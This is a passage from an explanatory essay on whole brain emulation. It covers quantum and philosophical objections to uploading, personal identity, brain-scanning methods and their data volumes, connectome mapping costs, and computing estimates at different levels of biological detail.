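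A quantum computer avoids this because its qubits can take on the entangled state, so it doesn't have to store the amplitudes. If entanglement stayed within cells, Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that the emulation would need about 10¹¹ connected quantum computers with 130,000 qubits each. But quantum computers can only calculate what an ordinary computer could calculate given enough time and memory. If Penrose is right that human understanding is not computable, quantum computers would not be enough either, and the builders would need hardware that uses the same kind of collapse as the brain.

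Scanning would be just as difficult, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Write a qubit's state as a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where a and b determine the chances of finding 0 or 1. Suppose a machine could copy both plain states, turning |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Quantum processes act on each part of a superposition separately, so the machine would turn the mixed state into a|00⟩ + b|11⟩. Two genuine copies would instead be

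a²|00⟩ + ab|01⟩ + ab|10⟩ + b²|11⟩

These are the same only if a or b is zero, meaning the qubit was not in a superposition of 0 and 1. Measuring the qubit first doesn't help, because measurement gives only a 0 or a 1 and destroys the superposition.

Quantum teleportation can move an unknown quantum state to another device, but it destroys the original. It might therefore allow a single upload from a living brain, but the quantum state could not be backed up. Chemical preservation would destroy the state before scanning began.

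The difficulty of copying quantum states may matter less than it seems, since a person might not need to keep their exact quantum state. In Orch OR, superpositions collapse many times a second, so losing the current one might mean losing only a moment of experience. Copying would be a serious problem only if quantum states stored memories or personality for years. Even Fisher's proposal mainly concerns quantum states that last seconds or minutes, and long-term memories survive a pause in the brain's electrical activity.

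### Analog computation and true randomness

Another worry is that brains use continuous quantities while digital computers use discrete numbers. In theory, a machine that exploited infinitely precise quantities could calculate things no ordinary computer can. Noise makes it implausible that a brain does this. If a computer stores a voltage that ranges over 120 millivolts as a 16-bit number, each step is about 2 microvolts. Sandberg and Bostrom put background noise in recordings of the brain's electric fields at tens of microvolts, so the rounding error would be much smaller than the noise. A modeller can add bits wherever finer differences matter.

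Some of the brain's noise may be truly random, while computers usually generate random-looking numbers from a formula. An emulation should work equally well with either, provided the formula's numbers have the right statistical properties and don't repeat too soon. Its builders could also attach a device that produces random numbers from quantum events. Replacing the brain's noise with random numbers would fail only if the apparent noise contains a hidden pattern that the brain uses, and there is no evidence of one. Sandberg and Bostrom rate true randomness, analog computation and quantum computation all as "very unlikely" to be necessary.

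### Mechanisms nobody has proposed

Refuting every known quantum theory of the brain would not rule out a mechanism nobody has thought of. Biologists still find new kinds of signal in nervous systems. In 2008, researchers reported that the worm *C. elegans* uses protons as a signal to control the rhythm of defecation. This was surprising, but a modeller can treat protons as one more chemical with a concentration. Most past discoveries can be modelled in a similar way, so an unknown mechanism is much more likely to add variables to a model than to require a quantum computer.

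An unknown mechanism might also be harmless because a model already includes its effects. For instance, if the mechanism always strengthens a certain type of synapse, measurements of that synapse would reflect this even if nobody knew the cause. A mechanism would be a greater problem if it stored information specific to a person that the scan did not record.

Researchers can estimate how much undiscovered mechanisms, quantum or otherwise, could affect a living neuron by giving it the same input many times. A model should be able to predict the part of the neuron's response that repeats. If a detailed classical model predicts nearly all of that part, undiscovered mechanisms can have little effect under those conditions. Slow changes such as learning would need much longer tests. If emulated flies kept failing to learn even when their wiring, chemistry and learning rules all seemed correct,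 researchers would have reason to look for a new mechanism, although the most likely explanation would still be a missing piece of ordinary chemistry.

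## Whether behaviour, consciousness and personal identity need the same level

A level of detail enough for one purpose may be too coarse for another. An employer wants an upload that can do the work. Anyone concerned for the upload's welfare wants to know whether it feels anything, and a person considering being scanned wants to know whether they would survive. Sandberg and Bostrom list these as separate success criteria and say it is not obvious how they relate. They think an emulation could fill a job even if no strong metaphysical assumption is true. An emulation can be conscious only if the same mental state can occur in different physical materials.

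### Doing a job

An emulation could do most jobs despite errors that would matter a great deal to the person scanned. An emulated accountant has to know tax law and follow a conversation, but could do the job without remembering a single childhood holiday. Its decisions have to be about as good as the original's, but they don't have to be the same. Skills are learned, so a model that averages over populations of neurons would probably lose them. A model of individual neurons might keep enough of them even if it got many synapses wrong.

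The philosopher Rosa Cao doubts that anything very unlike a brain could do everything a brain does. But in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), she is agnostic or even optimistic about machines that match very specific capacities under restricted conditions, because far fewer of the brain's functions matter in those cases. Most jobs require a broader range of capacities than that, but a much narrower range than a person uses over a whole life.

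Employers could also avoid slow drift by restarting an upload from a saved copy each day. Its learning rules would then only have to be accurate over a day. A faulty rule that eventually makes a synapse 10% too strong might make it only 0.1% too strong in the first day. The upload would remember nothing of the day before, so this would suit work that it could finish in a day or hand over in notes.

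The worker might not have to be an upload. If a generic human emulation could learn as people do, its owners could train it from scratch. That might take years of simulated life, but they could then copy the trained version as often as they liked.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Employers can test whether an emulation works, but nobody can test so directly whether it has experiences. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that it would if it had the same functional organisation as a conscious brain. A system's functional organisation consists of its components, the states each can be in, and the way each component's next state depends on the others and on outside input. The argument runs as follows:

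1. Assume that a silicon copy of Alice's brain has the same functional organisation as the original but no experiences.
2. Surgeons could in principle turn Alice's brain into such a copy by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that gives the same output for every input. Her organisation, and therefore her behaviour, would stay the same throughout.
3. Along the way, her experience would have to vanish suddenly or fade gradually.
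4. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one neuron could wipe out a whole field of experience. No known fundamental law of nature has a jump like that.
5. If it faded, Alice would at some stage see pale pink while sincerely describing bright red. She would be rational and attentive but wrong about nearly everything she was experiencing.
6. Both outcomes are implausible, so the assumption is probably false and the copy is conscious.

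The philosopher John Searle imagined instead that, as her experience fades, the patient realises she is going blind and tries to cry out, but hears her own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in her brain could produce this realisation. Her remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done if none had been replaced, and Searle does not suggest that the chips hold the new belief.

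A second version of the argument concerns what the experiences are like. Suppose the silicon copy sees blue where Alice sees red. If surgeons replaced her brain a tenth at a time, at least one step would have to change her experience enough to be noticeable. They could install the silicon version of that tenth as a backup, with a switch between the two circuits. Flipping the switch back and forth would change the colour she sees each time, yet she would never notice, because her brain's organisation would be the same either way. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading.

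Chalmers uses "organisation" to mean organisation described in enough detail to determine everything the system is disposed to do. He thinks the level of neurons is probably detailed enough and that a coarser level might be, but his argument does not depend on which level it is. If the argument works, an emulation that matches Alice's organisation at that level is conscious. The argument does not cover an upload that does Alice's job but would react differently to an insult, because its organisation differs from hers. Such an upload might still be conscious, but that would need a separate argument.

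The argument also weakens as the replaced parts get bigger. It would be very strange if replacing one neuron ended an experience, but less strange if replacing a whole hemisphere with a module that worked differently inside did so.

Software requires a further step, because a computer has no separate chip for each neuron. Its processors update many simulated neurons in turn and store the results. To cover this case, Chalmers imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny person, then merging their jobs until one person does everything from written records. He thinks experience would survive even this, as long as the pattern of cause and effect stayed the same.

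### Functions that may not transfer

Ned Block objects that Chalmers's argument assumes what it needs to show, that experience cannot change while behaviour stays fixed. That would be a serious fault in a proof, but Chalmers claims only that the alternatives are less plausible.

In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) doubts that Alice's behaviour would stay the same. A chip will never do exactly what a neuron does. It may respond a millisecond late, for example, and such differences accumulate as the surgeons replace more neurons. Her behaviour would then change at least slightly, and her experience might fade with it.

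Chalmers has replied that neurons are noisy, so a chip's responses only have to fall within the range the neuron might have produced. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest much the same standard for emulation. Godfrey-Smith answers that a neuron's own activity keeps changing how it responds, so small differences compound over time. He is probably right that the brain with chips would eventually behave differently from the one without. But missing a train would also have changed Alice's life, without making her any less conscious. Godfrey-Smith accepts that his objection only removes a reason for thinking the material is irrelevant, and does not show that biology matters.

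Cao bases her case on the close ties between the brain's signalling and its chemistry and metabolism. One of her examples is nitric oxide, which spreads so freely that a silicon replacement would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. This is a serious problem for chips in a living brain, but less serious for an emulation, which only has to calculate the concentration. Her worry about the amount of computation needed is harder to answer. Simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes a great deal of computing power, so an emulation might be impossible in practice if many such details matter.

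Chalmers's principle could then be true but of no use to anyone hoping to be uploaded. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is compatible with only neurons, glia and similar materials having the right organisation. But if important functions were missing, the upload would probably behave wrongly too. Cao's objection is therefore as much a problem for emulating behaviour as for emulating consciousness.

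Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, agree that silicon probably cannot match neurons exactly, but think this would at most rule out humanlike consciousness. They estimate that at least a thousand species about as sophisticated as humans have evolved or will evolve in the observable universe, probably with varied chemistry. They argue that it would be suspiciously lucky if only those built like us were conscious. An imperfect upload might similarly be conscious but have experiences unlike the original person's. They disagree about whether this reasoning extends to computers. Pober would assume that current chips cannot support consciousness until someone finds a reason to think they can, while Schwitzgebel is open to the possibility.

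### Biological naturalism

The neuroscientist Anil Seth defines biological naturalism as the view that only living things are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he defends it partly by pointing out that brains have no sharp division between software and hardware. A neuron constantly rebuilds itself, and some of its spikes may help prevent damaging chemicals from building up. Seth also thinks that conscious perception developed from the brain's predictions about the body, which help keep the body alive. A computer does not have to keep itself alive.

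Like the biological theory that Mandelbaum leaves open, this view implies that no amount of software detail would make an upload conscious. Seth compares simulating a brain to simulating a rainstorm, which doesn't make anything inside the computer wet. Intelligence is different because it depends on what a system does, so a good enough simulation of intelligent behaviour may actually be intelligent. An upload could therefore do skilled work, such as accounting, without feeling anything.

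A comment in the online discussion *contra anil seth on ai consciousness* offers the opposite analogy, that a simulated calculator really does add. Seth accepts that a simulation of a computation is a real computation. Neither analogy shows whether experience is more like rain or addition.

The details of Seth's account are also open to dispute. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes a biological view but doubts that it should rest on prediction. His example is a male funnel-web spider, which could spend decades in a den with few surprises but has to go out and face many to mate. He argues that action is for getting things done, not for making sensory input more predictable. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, adds that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things, in which case engineers could perhaps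 build them into a machine.

The blog post *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* distinguishes two things biological naturalists can mean when they say that computers are made of the wrong material. They may mean that computers cannot match some sophisticated ability that consciousness requires, in which case a fully capable upload would prove them wrong. Or they may mean that computers could match the behaviour without having the experience. Nothing an upload did could refute that, including reporting experiences, because an accurate copy of a person would make the same reports whether or not it felt anything.

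### Integrated information theory

Under integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, consciousness also depends on hardware, but the hardware need not be alive. The theory identifies consciousness with a physical system's power to affect its own states as a whole, beyond what its parts could do separately. Φ (phi) measures this power and is zero if the system's parts work independently.

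The Φ of a computer running an upload would depend on how its transistors affect one another, because the simulated neurons would not count as parts. Proponents of integrated information theory expect an ordinary computer to break up into many tiny units, each with very little Φ. According to *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), this would hold for any program, even a "flawless simulation of a human brain". Modelling every molecule would therefore help no more than modelling point neurons.

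*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) explains that the theory would count a silicon brain as conscious if its physical parts affected one another much as a natural brain's do. In a Communications of the ACM interview, a proponent of the theory suggests that neuromorphic computers, whose circuits resemble networks of neurons, could have much more integrated information than ordinary computers. The same scan might then produce an upload that is conscious on one machine but not on another, even though it behaves identically on both.

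Experiments on people give the theory some support. The cortex responds to a magnetic pulse in a complex and widespread way when people are awake, and in a simpler or more local way during deep sleep or general anaesthesia. But an accurate emulation would show the same difference in its simulated cortex. The experiments therefore link consciousness to integrated activity in brains, without showing that the integration has to be in the hardware.

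Suppose engineers replaced Alice's neurons with a silicon network that had the right physical structure, and then moved the same organisation onto an ordinary computer. Her behaviour would not change, but integrated information theory implies that nearly all her experience would disappear. Chalmers's argument makes this hard to accept but does not prove it impossible. Integrated information theory and some quantum theories of consciousness are therefore reasons to doubt that the level of detail needed to reproduce behaviour also determines whether an upload is conscious.

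### Being the same person

Whether greater detail can help someone survive uploading depends on what makes a person the same over time. On a psychological-continuity view, a person survives if their later memories, intentions and character develop from earlier ones in the right way, so an accurate enough upload can be the same person as the original. On a physical-continuity view, a person survives only if their living brain or body does. A copy made from a preserved brain is then someone else, even if it matches the original atom for atom.

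Copying is a problem for the psychological view. Suppose a company runs two uploads, A and B, from one scan of Alice. If both are Alice, then A and B are the same person, yet they could be in separate rooms and disagree. If Alice survived only when there was exactly one upload, then whether A is Alice would depend on whether B exists. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that psychological continuity matters more than strict identity, and Alice could be psychologically continuous with both uploads. Sandberg and Bostrom allow for this by accepting an upload that is either the same person or a "surviving continuer".

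Psychological continuity comes in degrees, and if it is what matters for personal identity, ordinary life suggests how much change people tolerate. In *Can consciousness be simulated?* (2022), a blog post about gradual replacement, the writer claims to be the same person as ten years earlier, despite having changed, because the change was continuous. By this standard, an upload seems close enough if it differs from the person at the time of the scan by less than that person would change over the next decade. But ageing adds experiences that grow out of earlier ones, while scanning errors only remove or distort what was there.

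Amnesia is a closer comparison for lost memories. Families usually still see people who have forgotten years of their lives as the same people, so an upload with similar gaps might count as the original person, though damaged. False memories could be worse. If builders filled gaps in the scan with averages from other people, the upload might confidently remember things that never happened to Alice, or have a temperament closer to the average person's.

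Long-term medication rarely turns people into someone else, which suggests that a person could also survive emulation with imperfect learning rules. But patients can often change the dose or stop, while an upload would depend on its operators to notice and correct any drift in its mood or learning.

All three comparisons involve a brain that stays alive, so they cannot persuade someone who thinks survival requires a continuously living brain. They might accept gradual replacement of their neurons, depending on how much physical change they think a brain can survive, but would still reject scanning after death, however detailed the emulation.

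Restarting, the employer's remedy for drift, also works badly for anyone who hopes to live on as an upload. Losing one day to a restart is like forgetting a night. Restarting every evening would keep the upload accurate but prevent it from retaining anything it experienced or learned. People who want to live on would need learning rules that stay accurate for years, which might require more biochemical detail than employers need.

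### Uploads that work before anyone agrees what they are

Emulations could therefore transform the economy before most people were willing to be uploaded. One good scan could supply many copies. Employers would need the copies to work at an acceptable cost, but would not need to know whether they were conscious or whether the person scanned had survived. If a fairly coarse model of neurons and synapses were enough for useful work, productive uploads could arrive while both questions remained open.

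Disagreement about whether uploads are conscious, or are the same people as the originals, could still slow their spread. Governments might restrict copying or require owners to treat uploads as people, and few people might volunteer for a scan that destroys the brain. But a shortage of volunteers would matter less than for most technologies, because companies could copy the few uploads they had.

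Coarse uploads might also be impossible, because even ordinary work could depend on the details that Cao and Godfrey-Smith emphasise. Productive uploads would then arrive only once finer models existed, and people might still dispute whether those uploads were conscious.

People who hope to survive as uploads would have a reason to wait even if employers had none. If a scan destroys the brain and leaves out details that turn out to matter for memory or character, a better model cannot recover them later.

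## What a scan must record at each level

Most proposed ways of scanning a brain destroy it, so researchers must decide what to record before they scan. Electron microscopes can already show every synapse in a small piece of tissue, which is most of the information needed for a wiring diagram. Even at higher resolution, they would show very little of the chemistry that more detailed models require.

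### From tissue to wiring diagram

The usual method has six steps:

1. Fixation. Technicians pump chemicals through the brain's blood vessels to hold its structure in place, and then remove the brain.
2. Staining. They soak the tissue in heavy metals such as osmium, which make cell membranes visible to an electron microscope, and set it in hard plastic.
3. Slicing. A diamond knife cuts the block into slices about 30 to 50 nanometres thick.
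4. Imaging. An electron microscope photographs every slice.
5. Tracing. Software aligns the images, follows each neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses.
6. Proofreading. People look for places where the software has split one neuron into pieces or merged two neurons into one.

Some machines photograph the surface of the block instead, then shave off that layer and photograph the next. This avoids handling fragile slices, but gives only one chance to image each layer. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a machine that collects the slices on a long tape, where they can be kept permanently. If the first scan missed an important detail, the builders could image the slices again, provided fixation and staining had preserved that detail.

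Tracing has to be very reliable because axons are long compared with the thickness of a slice. An axon 1 millimetre long crosses 50,000 slices that are 20 nanometres thick. If the software loses track of it once in every 10,000 slices on average, the chance of following it to the end is e^(−5), or less than 1%. Raising that chance to 90% would require an error rate of about one in 475,000 slices. A torn or missing slice makes errors much more likely.

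### Resolution and data volume

The thinnest axons and the necks of dendritic spines are about 50 nanometres wide. To follow them, Sandberg and Bostrom propose a resolution of 5 nanometres in two directions, which puts ten pixels across the thinnest fibre. In the third direction, they accept a resolution of 50 nanometres, the thickness of a slice. Each voxel, or three-dimensional pixel, has a volume of 5 × 5 × 50 = 1,250 cubic nanometres. A brain of 1.4 litres is 1.4 × 10²⁴ cubic nanometres, so the scan would contain about 1.1 × 10²¹ voxels.

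With voxels this deep, a 50-nanometre axon that runs parallel to the cut may lie within only one or two slices, which makes it easy to lose. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore calculate with cubes 10 nanometres wide. Each cube has a volume of 1,000 cubic nanometres, so the total amount of data hardly changes. The table assumes 2 bytes per voxel. An exabyte is 10¹⁸ bytes, and a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes.

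| | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 500 mm³ | 1,000–1,400 cm³ |
| Voxels, 10 nm cubes | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 1–1.4 × 10²¹ |
| Raw data, 10 nm cubes | 1 exabyte | 2–2.8 zettabytes |
| Raw data, 5 × 5 × 50 nm voxels | 0.8 exabytes | 1.6–2.2 zettabytes |
| Raw data, 25 nm cubes | 64 petabytes | 128–180 exabytes |
| 10 nm cubes after 128-fold compression | 8 petabytes | 16–22 exabytes |

These results match the totals that Zanichelli and colleagues give, about 1 exabyte for a mouse and 2 to 2.8 zettabytes for a human. The largest scan of human tissue produced 1.4 petabytes from 1.05 cubic millimetres, which scales up to 1.3 to 1.9 zettabytes for a whole brain, fairly close to their human estimate.

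The world had about 16 zettabytes of digital storage in 2025, so one uncompressed human scan would take up 12 to 18% of it. Compression makes storage much less of an obstacle. One method shrinks electron microscope images 128-fold without spoiling the tracing of neurons. But images good enough for tracing might lack details that a finer model needs, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect early projects to keep enough raw data to show the contents of cells. The 2008 roadmap describes an alternative, which is to trace each block as it comes off the microscope and then delete the images. That would be risky because the brain can't be scanned again.

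### What each level needs

| Level | What the scan must supply | What electron microscopy shows |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Populations | Long-range fibres and the density of cells | More than enough |
| 4. Spiking neurons | Every synapse, its strength, and whether it excites or inhibits | Synapses and their size; often whether they excite or inhibit; strength only indirectly |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Also the shape of each neuron, its ion channels and receptors, and electrical connections | Shape; not the types of channel or receptor; electrical connections only with difficulty |
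| 6. Metabolome | Also concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules | Only hints, from the packages that hold transmitters |
| 7–8. Proteins and their complexes | Also amounts of each protein, gene activity and how proteins have combined | Almost nothing |
| 9–10. Positions of complexes and single molecules | Also where each one is | Larger structures inside the cell, but not which molecules they contain |

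A model of populations of neurons could use a much coarser scan. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of laboratories in Asia and the Pacific, plans to map a human brain with X-rays at a resolution of 300 nanometres, enough to show cells and long fibres but not synapses. It has reached 1 cubic millimetre per minute. At that rate, scanning a brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres would take 2.3 years of continuous work.

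At level 4, electron microscope images give some clues about function. In the cortex, synapses with a thick dark layer on the receiving side are mostly excitatory, and those with a thin layer are mostly inhibitory. Small clear vesicles, the packages that store transmitter, usually hold fast-acting transmitters. Larger ones with dark cores hold dopamine, noradrenaline or serotonin, and the largest hold neuropeptides. Sandberg and Bostrom found no evidence that a vesicle's appearance reveals any more about its contents. Software can now identify transmitters more precisely in flies, and FlyWire lists a main transmitter for most of its neurons.

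In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that microscopes already had the resolution needed for level 5. That resolution is enough to record the shapes of neurons, but a compartment model also needs each cell's channels and receptors. They describe a database of cortical neurons with 234 measurements of shape, 135 of electrical responses and 51 of genes for each cell. An electron microscope can supply only the shape measurements. For levels finer than 5, they accept that higher resolution would help little, and that scanners would have to identify proteins, perhaps their chemical states, and the products of active genes.

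A scan for the finest levels might have to take the brain apart molecule by molecule. In 1994, the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle proposed a version of this in which tiny machines would take three years to record the position of every atom. Nobody has produced a detailed design for such a machine.

### Making the tissue bigger

Researchers can see particular molecules with an ordinary light microscope by attaching glowing labels to them. But these microscopes blur details closer together than about 250 nanometres across the image and 550 nanometres in depth, so the thinnest axons are far too small to follow. Expansion microscopy solves this by enlarging the tissue. Researchers infuse the tissue with a gel like the absorbent material in nappies, anchor its proteins to the gel, and add water. The gel swells evenly in all directions and pulls the proteins apart. After a 16-fold expansion, a 50-nanometre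 axon is 800 nanometres wide.

LICONN, a method published in 2025, used this to trace all the neurons in samples of mouse brain. It expanded tissue about 16-fold and imaged roughly a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of cortex in 6.5 hours, at a resolution of about 20 nanometres across the image and 50 in depth. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it traced neurons about as accurately as the best electron microscope methods. It also labelled proteins that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses, and a protein that marks the gap junctions of astrocytes, a type of glial cell.

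LICONN is still slow. At the same speed, one microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain. The microscope was a fairly cheap standard model, though, so a project could buy many of them or use faster ones. Size is also a difficulty, because expanding tissue 16-fold in each direction increases its volume 4,096-fold. A mouse brain would become 2 litres of gel, and a human brain nearly 5,000 litres. Technicians would expand thin sections separately, and would have to keep distortions small enough to match the sections up again.

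Molecular labels still cover far fewer molecules than a biochemical model needs. Each label usually marks one kind of molecule, so researchers have to stain, image and wash the same tissue repeatedly to map many kinds. One team has located more than 20 proteins in a single specimen this way, but the brain uses hundreds of signalling molecules, each with its own receptors. The LICONN team trained software to predict the locations of certain synaptic proteins from the structural image alone, and it did well on tissue not used in training. This could save a lot of staining, but the software can only predict proteins that leave some visible trace, and it might miss ways in which a person's brain differs from the usual pattern.

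### Giving each neuron a barcode

Labels can also make tracing easier. In protein barcoding, viruses carry genes for a set of marker proteins into the brain, and each neuron makes a random combination of them. If two fragments on either side of a damaged slice have the same combination, they probably belong to the same neuron. The nonprofit E11 Bio is developing a version called PRISM, which reads the barcodes in expanded tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues describe it as unproven at scale.

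With 25 markers, each either present or absent, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible barcodes. In a brain with 80 billion neurons, about 2,400 neurons would share each barcode. This is less of a problem than it seems because most neurons with the same barcode would be far apart. A neuron connected to 4,000 others has about a 1 in 8,400 chance of sharing its barcode with one of them, so about 10 million neurons in the whole brain would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to. Their positions would help to tell many of them apart.

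Delivering the genes is harder, because viruses injected into the bloodstream currently reach only 5 to 20% of brain cells. A marker protein may also be plentiful in the cell body but scarce at the far end of the axon. Neurons have to be alive to make the proteins, so anyone who wanted to be uploaded would need a form of gene therapy throughout the brain before being scanned, and barcoding could not help with brains already in storage.

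### What researchers have mapped

The adult fruit fly is the largest animal with a finished connectome. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that building one such map, FlyWire, took 21 million images. People have now checked 139,255 of its neurons. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* describes the male map as finished too, although more than half of its detected connections still lack a checked neuron at one or both ends.

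Several teams have imaged the whole brain of a larval zebrafish finely enough to see synapses, but proofreading the wiring traced from those images has taken longer. Early in 2026, Schons expected the first complete map of a larval zebrafish brain to be finished that year, using the fish whose neural activity provided the data for ZAPBench.

Only samples of mammalian brains have been mapped. The mouse sample, a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, is 0.2% of the brain and contains about 523 million detected synapses. By January 2025, people had checked the axons of about 1,700 of its roughly 120,000 neurons. The human sample is a piece of temporal cortex that surgeons removed while treating epilepsy. It contains about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses, and the original release included only 104 checked cells. Zanichelli and colleagues give the sample's share of the brain as 0.00007% in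 one place and 0.000001% in another. The first figure is close, since 1.05 cubic millimetres is about 0.00009% of a 1,200 cubic centimetre brain, but the second is far too small.

A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse connectome by 2033. Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the images for FlyWire, is instead leading a $19 million effort at the University of Vermont to image smaller samples for biologists who have no access to the technology. The Transmitter reports that he prefers this to another "Mount Everest" connectome. Emulation researchers could compare many small samples to learn how much brains differ, which they cannot learn from a single complete map.

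### What a map costs

Mapping the worm in the 1980s cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent projects in flies and zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. Mouse neurons are much larger and more branched, and checking a single one can take 40 hours.

According to Schons's summary of a 2023 Wellcome Trust report, imaging for a mouse connectome would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 to 300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7 to 21 billion, or $100 to 300 for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons, and the whole project could take 17 years. Zanichelli and colleagues give a lower figure for proofreading, upwards of $1 billion. In both estimates, human labour is the main expense.

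That may be changing quickly. PATHFINDER, a system that Google researchers introduced in 2025, generates many possible ways to join fragments and uses a second model to assess whether each result looks like a real neuron. With it, proofreaders could check about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour, 84 times as much as before. If that rate is for one person, a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours of work. At $10 an hour, the rate Zanichelli and colleagues use for outsourced proofreading, that would cost $74 million. However, PATHFINDER achieved this speed on high-quality images, and many images of a whole brain will be worse.

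Checking a human brain's reconstruction would still take about 18 billion hours, or 9 million people working for a year. A human connectome therefore requires software whose output needs almost no checking, as well as far more microscopes. The fastest electron microscopes now use 91 beams and average 100 to 200 million voxels per second, including stoppages. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that scanning a human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. Advanced instruments cost $0.5 million to $10 million each, so the microscopes alone could cost between $15 billion and $300 billion.

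In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom were more optimistic. They assumed that 1,000 microscopes with 1,000 beams each would record a million voxels per second per beam, and that only a tenth of the brain would need the finest resolution. Under those assumptions, imaging would take less than four years. Actual microscopes have a tenth as many beams, and nobody has shown that the other nine-tenths of the brain can be scanned coarsely without losing axons.

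Schons estimates that the first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, assuming that software takes over nearly all the proofreading. Scaling up a thousandfold gives about $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for each later one. These are rough extrapolations, but they suggest that money and industrial capacity limit our ability to map the human brain's wiring more than physics does. Fixed tissue doesn't move or decay quickly, so a project can keep adding microscopes or take more time.

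### From structure to function

Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can distinguish cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a living brain. The largest recordings cover about a million neurons in mice, roughly 1% of the brain, and hundreds in humans. Public archives hold about 3.3 million neuron-hours of single-neuron recordings from animals. One mouse brain generates that much activity in less than three minutes, and a human brain in about a seventh of a second.

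Zanichelli and colleagues therefore regard data as a more fundamental limit than computing power. According to Schons, a single computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, and the worm has only 302. Modellers have had enough computing power for a simple model of the worm for decades, but they still lack the measurements to set each neuron's parameters.

For a human brain, most of those parameters would have to come from the scan. Researchers would need a general rule for predicting how a cell responds from what a scan can show, such as the cell's shape, the size of its synapses and the proteins it contains.

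Earlier studies give mixed evidence on how well this would work. The activity of certain genes in a neuron correlates strongly with how much current its ion channels carry, which suggests that molecular labels would help a great deal. Shape alone is less dependable, since some studies of large pyramidal cells in layer 5 of the cortex found that a cell's shape predicts its firing pattern, while others found no link. A scan could therefore record the wiring perfectly and still leave modellers unsure about the behaviour of many cells.

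Zanichelli and colleagues would learn the rule from their detail-first experiments, which record and map the same small animals. They see the mouse as the critical test because it would be the first animal in which modellers had to rely on the rule for most neurons. They also suggest recording from mouse neurons and then labelling the receptors in the same cells, to find the smallest set of molecules that predicts how synapses behave. Expansion microscopy can perhaps already supply a dozen labels in small samples, but if hundreds were needed, scanning would require methods that don't exist yet.

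Researchers would also need to measure human cells, since a rule learned in fish may not hold for people. Surgeons sometimes remove healthy brain tissue to reach a tumour or the source of seizures, and researchers can keep slices of it alive long enough to record from single cells. These recordings could calibrate the rule for parts of the cortex. Deep regions would be much harder to cover because surgeons rarely remove tissue from them.

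### Capturing a moment of activity

Fixation stops all activity, so a scan of fixed tissue can't show what the brain was doing just before. Sandberg and Bostrom list what might be lost: the firing that holds a thought in working memory, calcium concentrations, how depleted each synapse's vesicles are, and modulators moving between cells. They expect the upload to forget the period just before the scan. They consider it very unlikely that emulation requires a record of this activity, but if it did, most proposed scanning methods would be useless.

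Sandberg and Bostrom's main evidence is that people can recover after their brain activity has stopped. They cite people who nearly drowned in cold water, whose brains cooled until activity stopped, and who later regained their abilities and identity. Memories also survive operations in which surgeons cool the body deeply. They also mention patients who wake from comas, but this is weaker evidence because a comatose brain is usually still active.

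The cold-water cases are good evidence that a person's memories and character do not depend on neurons firing continuously. They are less informative about whether a scan must record the brain's chemistry, because cooling slows chemical reactions without removing the molecules. A brain that warms up again still has most of its proteins and modulators, while an upload would have only what the scan recorded and what its builders filled in.

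An emulation could probably use typical values for the fastest-changing quantities, since a neuron's voltage returns to rest within a fraction of a second and its calcium level soon follows. Slower chemistry is a bigger concern because a memory formed an hour before the scan may still depend on temporary changes to proteins, and a scan that missed those changes would lose the memory. Most people would accept losing a few hours of memories. Losing the chemical marks that keep old synapses strong would be far worse, but those marks last for years, so a scan could look for them in fixed tissue with the right labels.

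The builders would also have to start the emulation in a state from which normal activity can develop. Random starting values might cause something like a seizure. A pattern typical of deep sleep or anaesthesia would probably be safer.

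## How much computing each level takes

A finished scan gives modellers the starting state of every part of the brain that their model represents. To run the model in real time, a computer has to update each part many times a second. The speed it needs is a product of three numbers:

FLOPS = parts × operations per part per step × steps per second

The memory an emulation needs is the number of parts in the model multiplied by the bytes that describe each one. Finer models have more parts and usually need shorter time steps, because smaller parts change faster, so the computing required rises steeply with detail.

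### The roadmap's estimates

Sandberg and Bostrom calculated this for a human brain at levels 3 to 10 of the roadmap. In the table, a terabyte (TB) is 10¹² bytes, a petabyte (PB) 10¹⁵, an exabyte (EB) 10¹⁸ and a zettabyte (ZB) 10²¹.

| Level | Parts | Operations per part per step | Steps per second | FLOPS | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Populations | 10¹³ connections | 1 | 10² | 10¹⁵ | 50 TB |
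| 4. Spiking neurons | 10¹⁵ connections | 10 | 10³ | 10¹⁸ | 8 PB |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10¹⁵ compartments | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²² | 10 PB |
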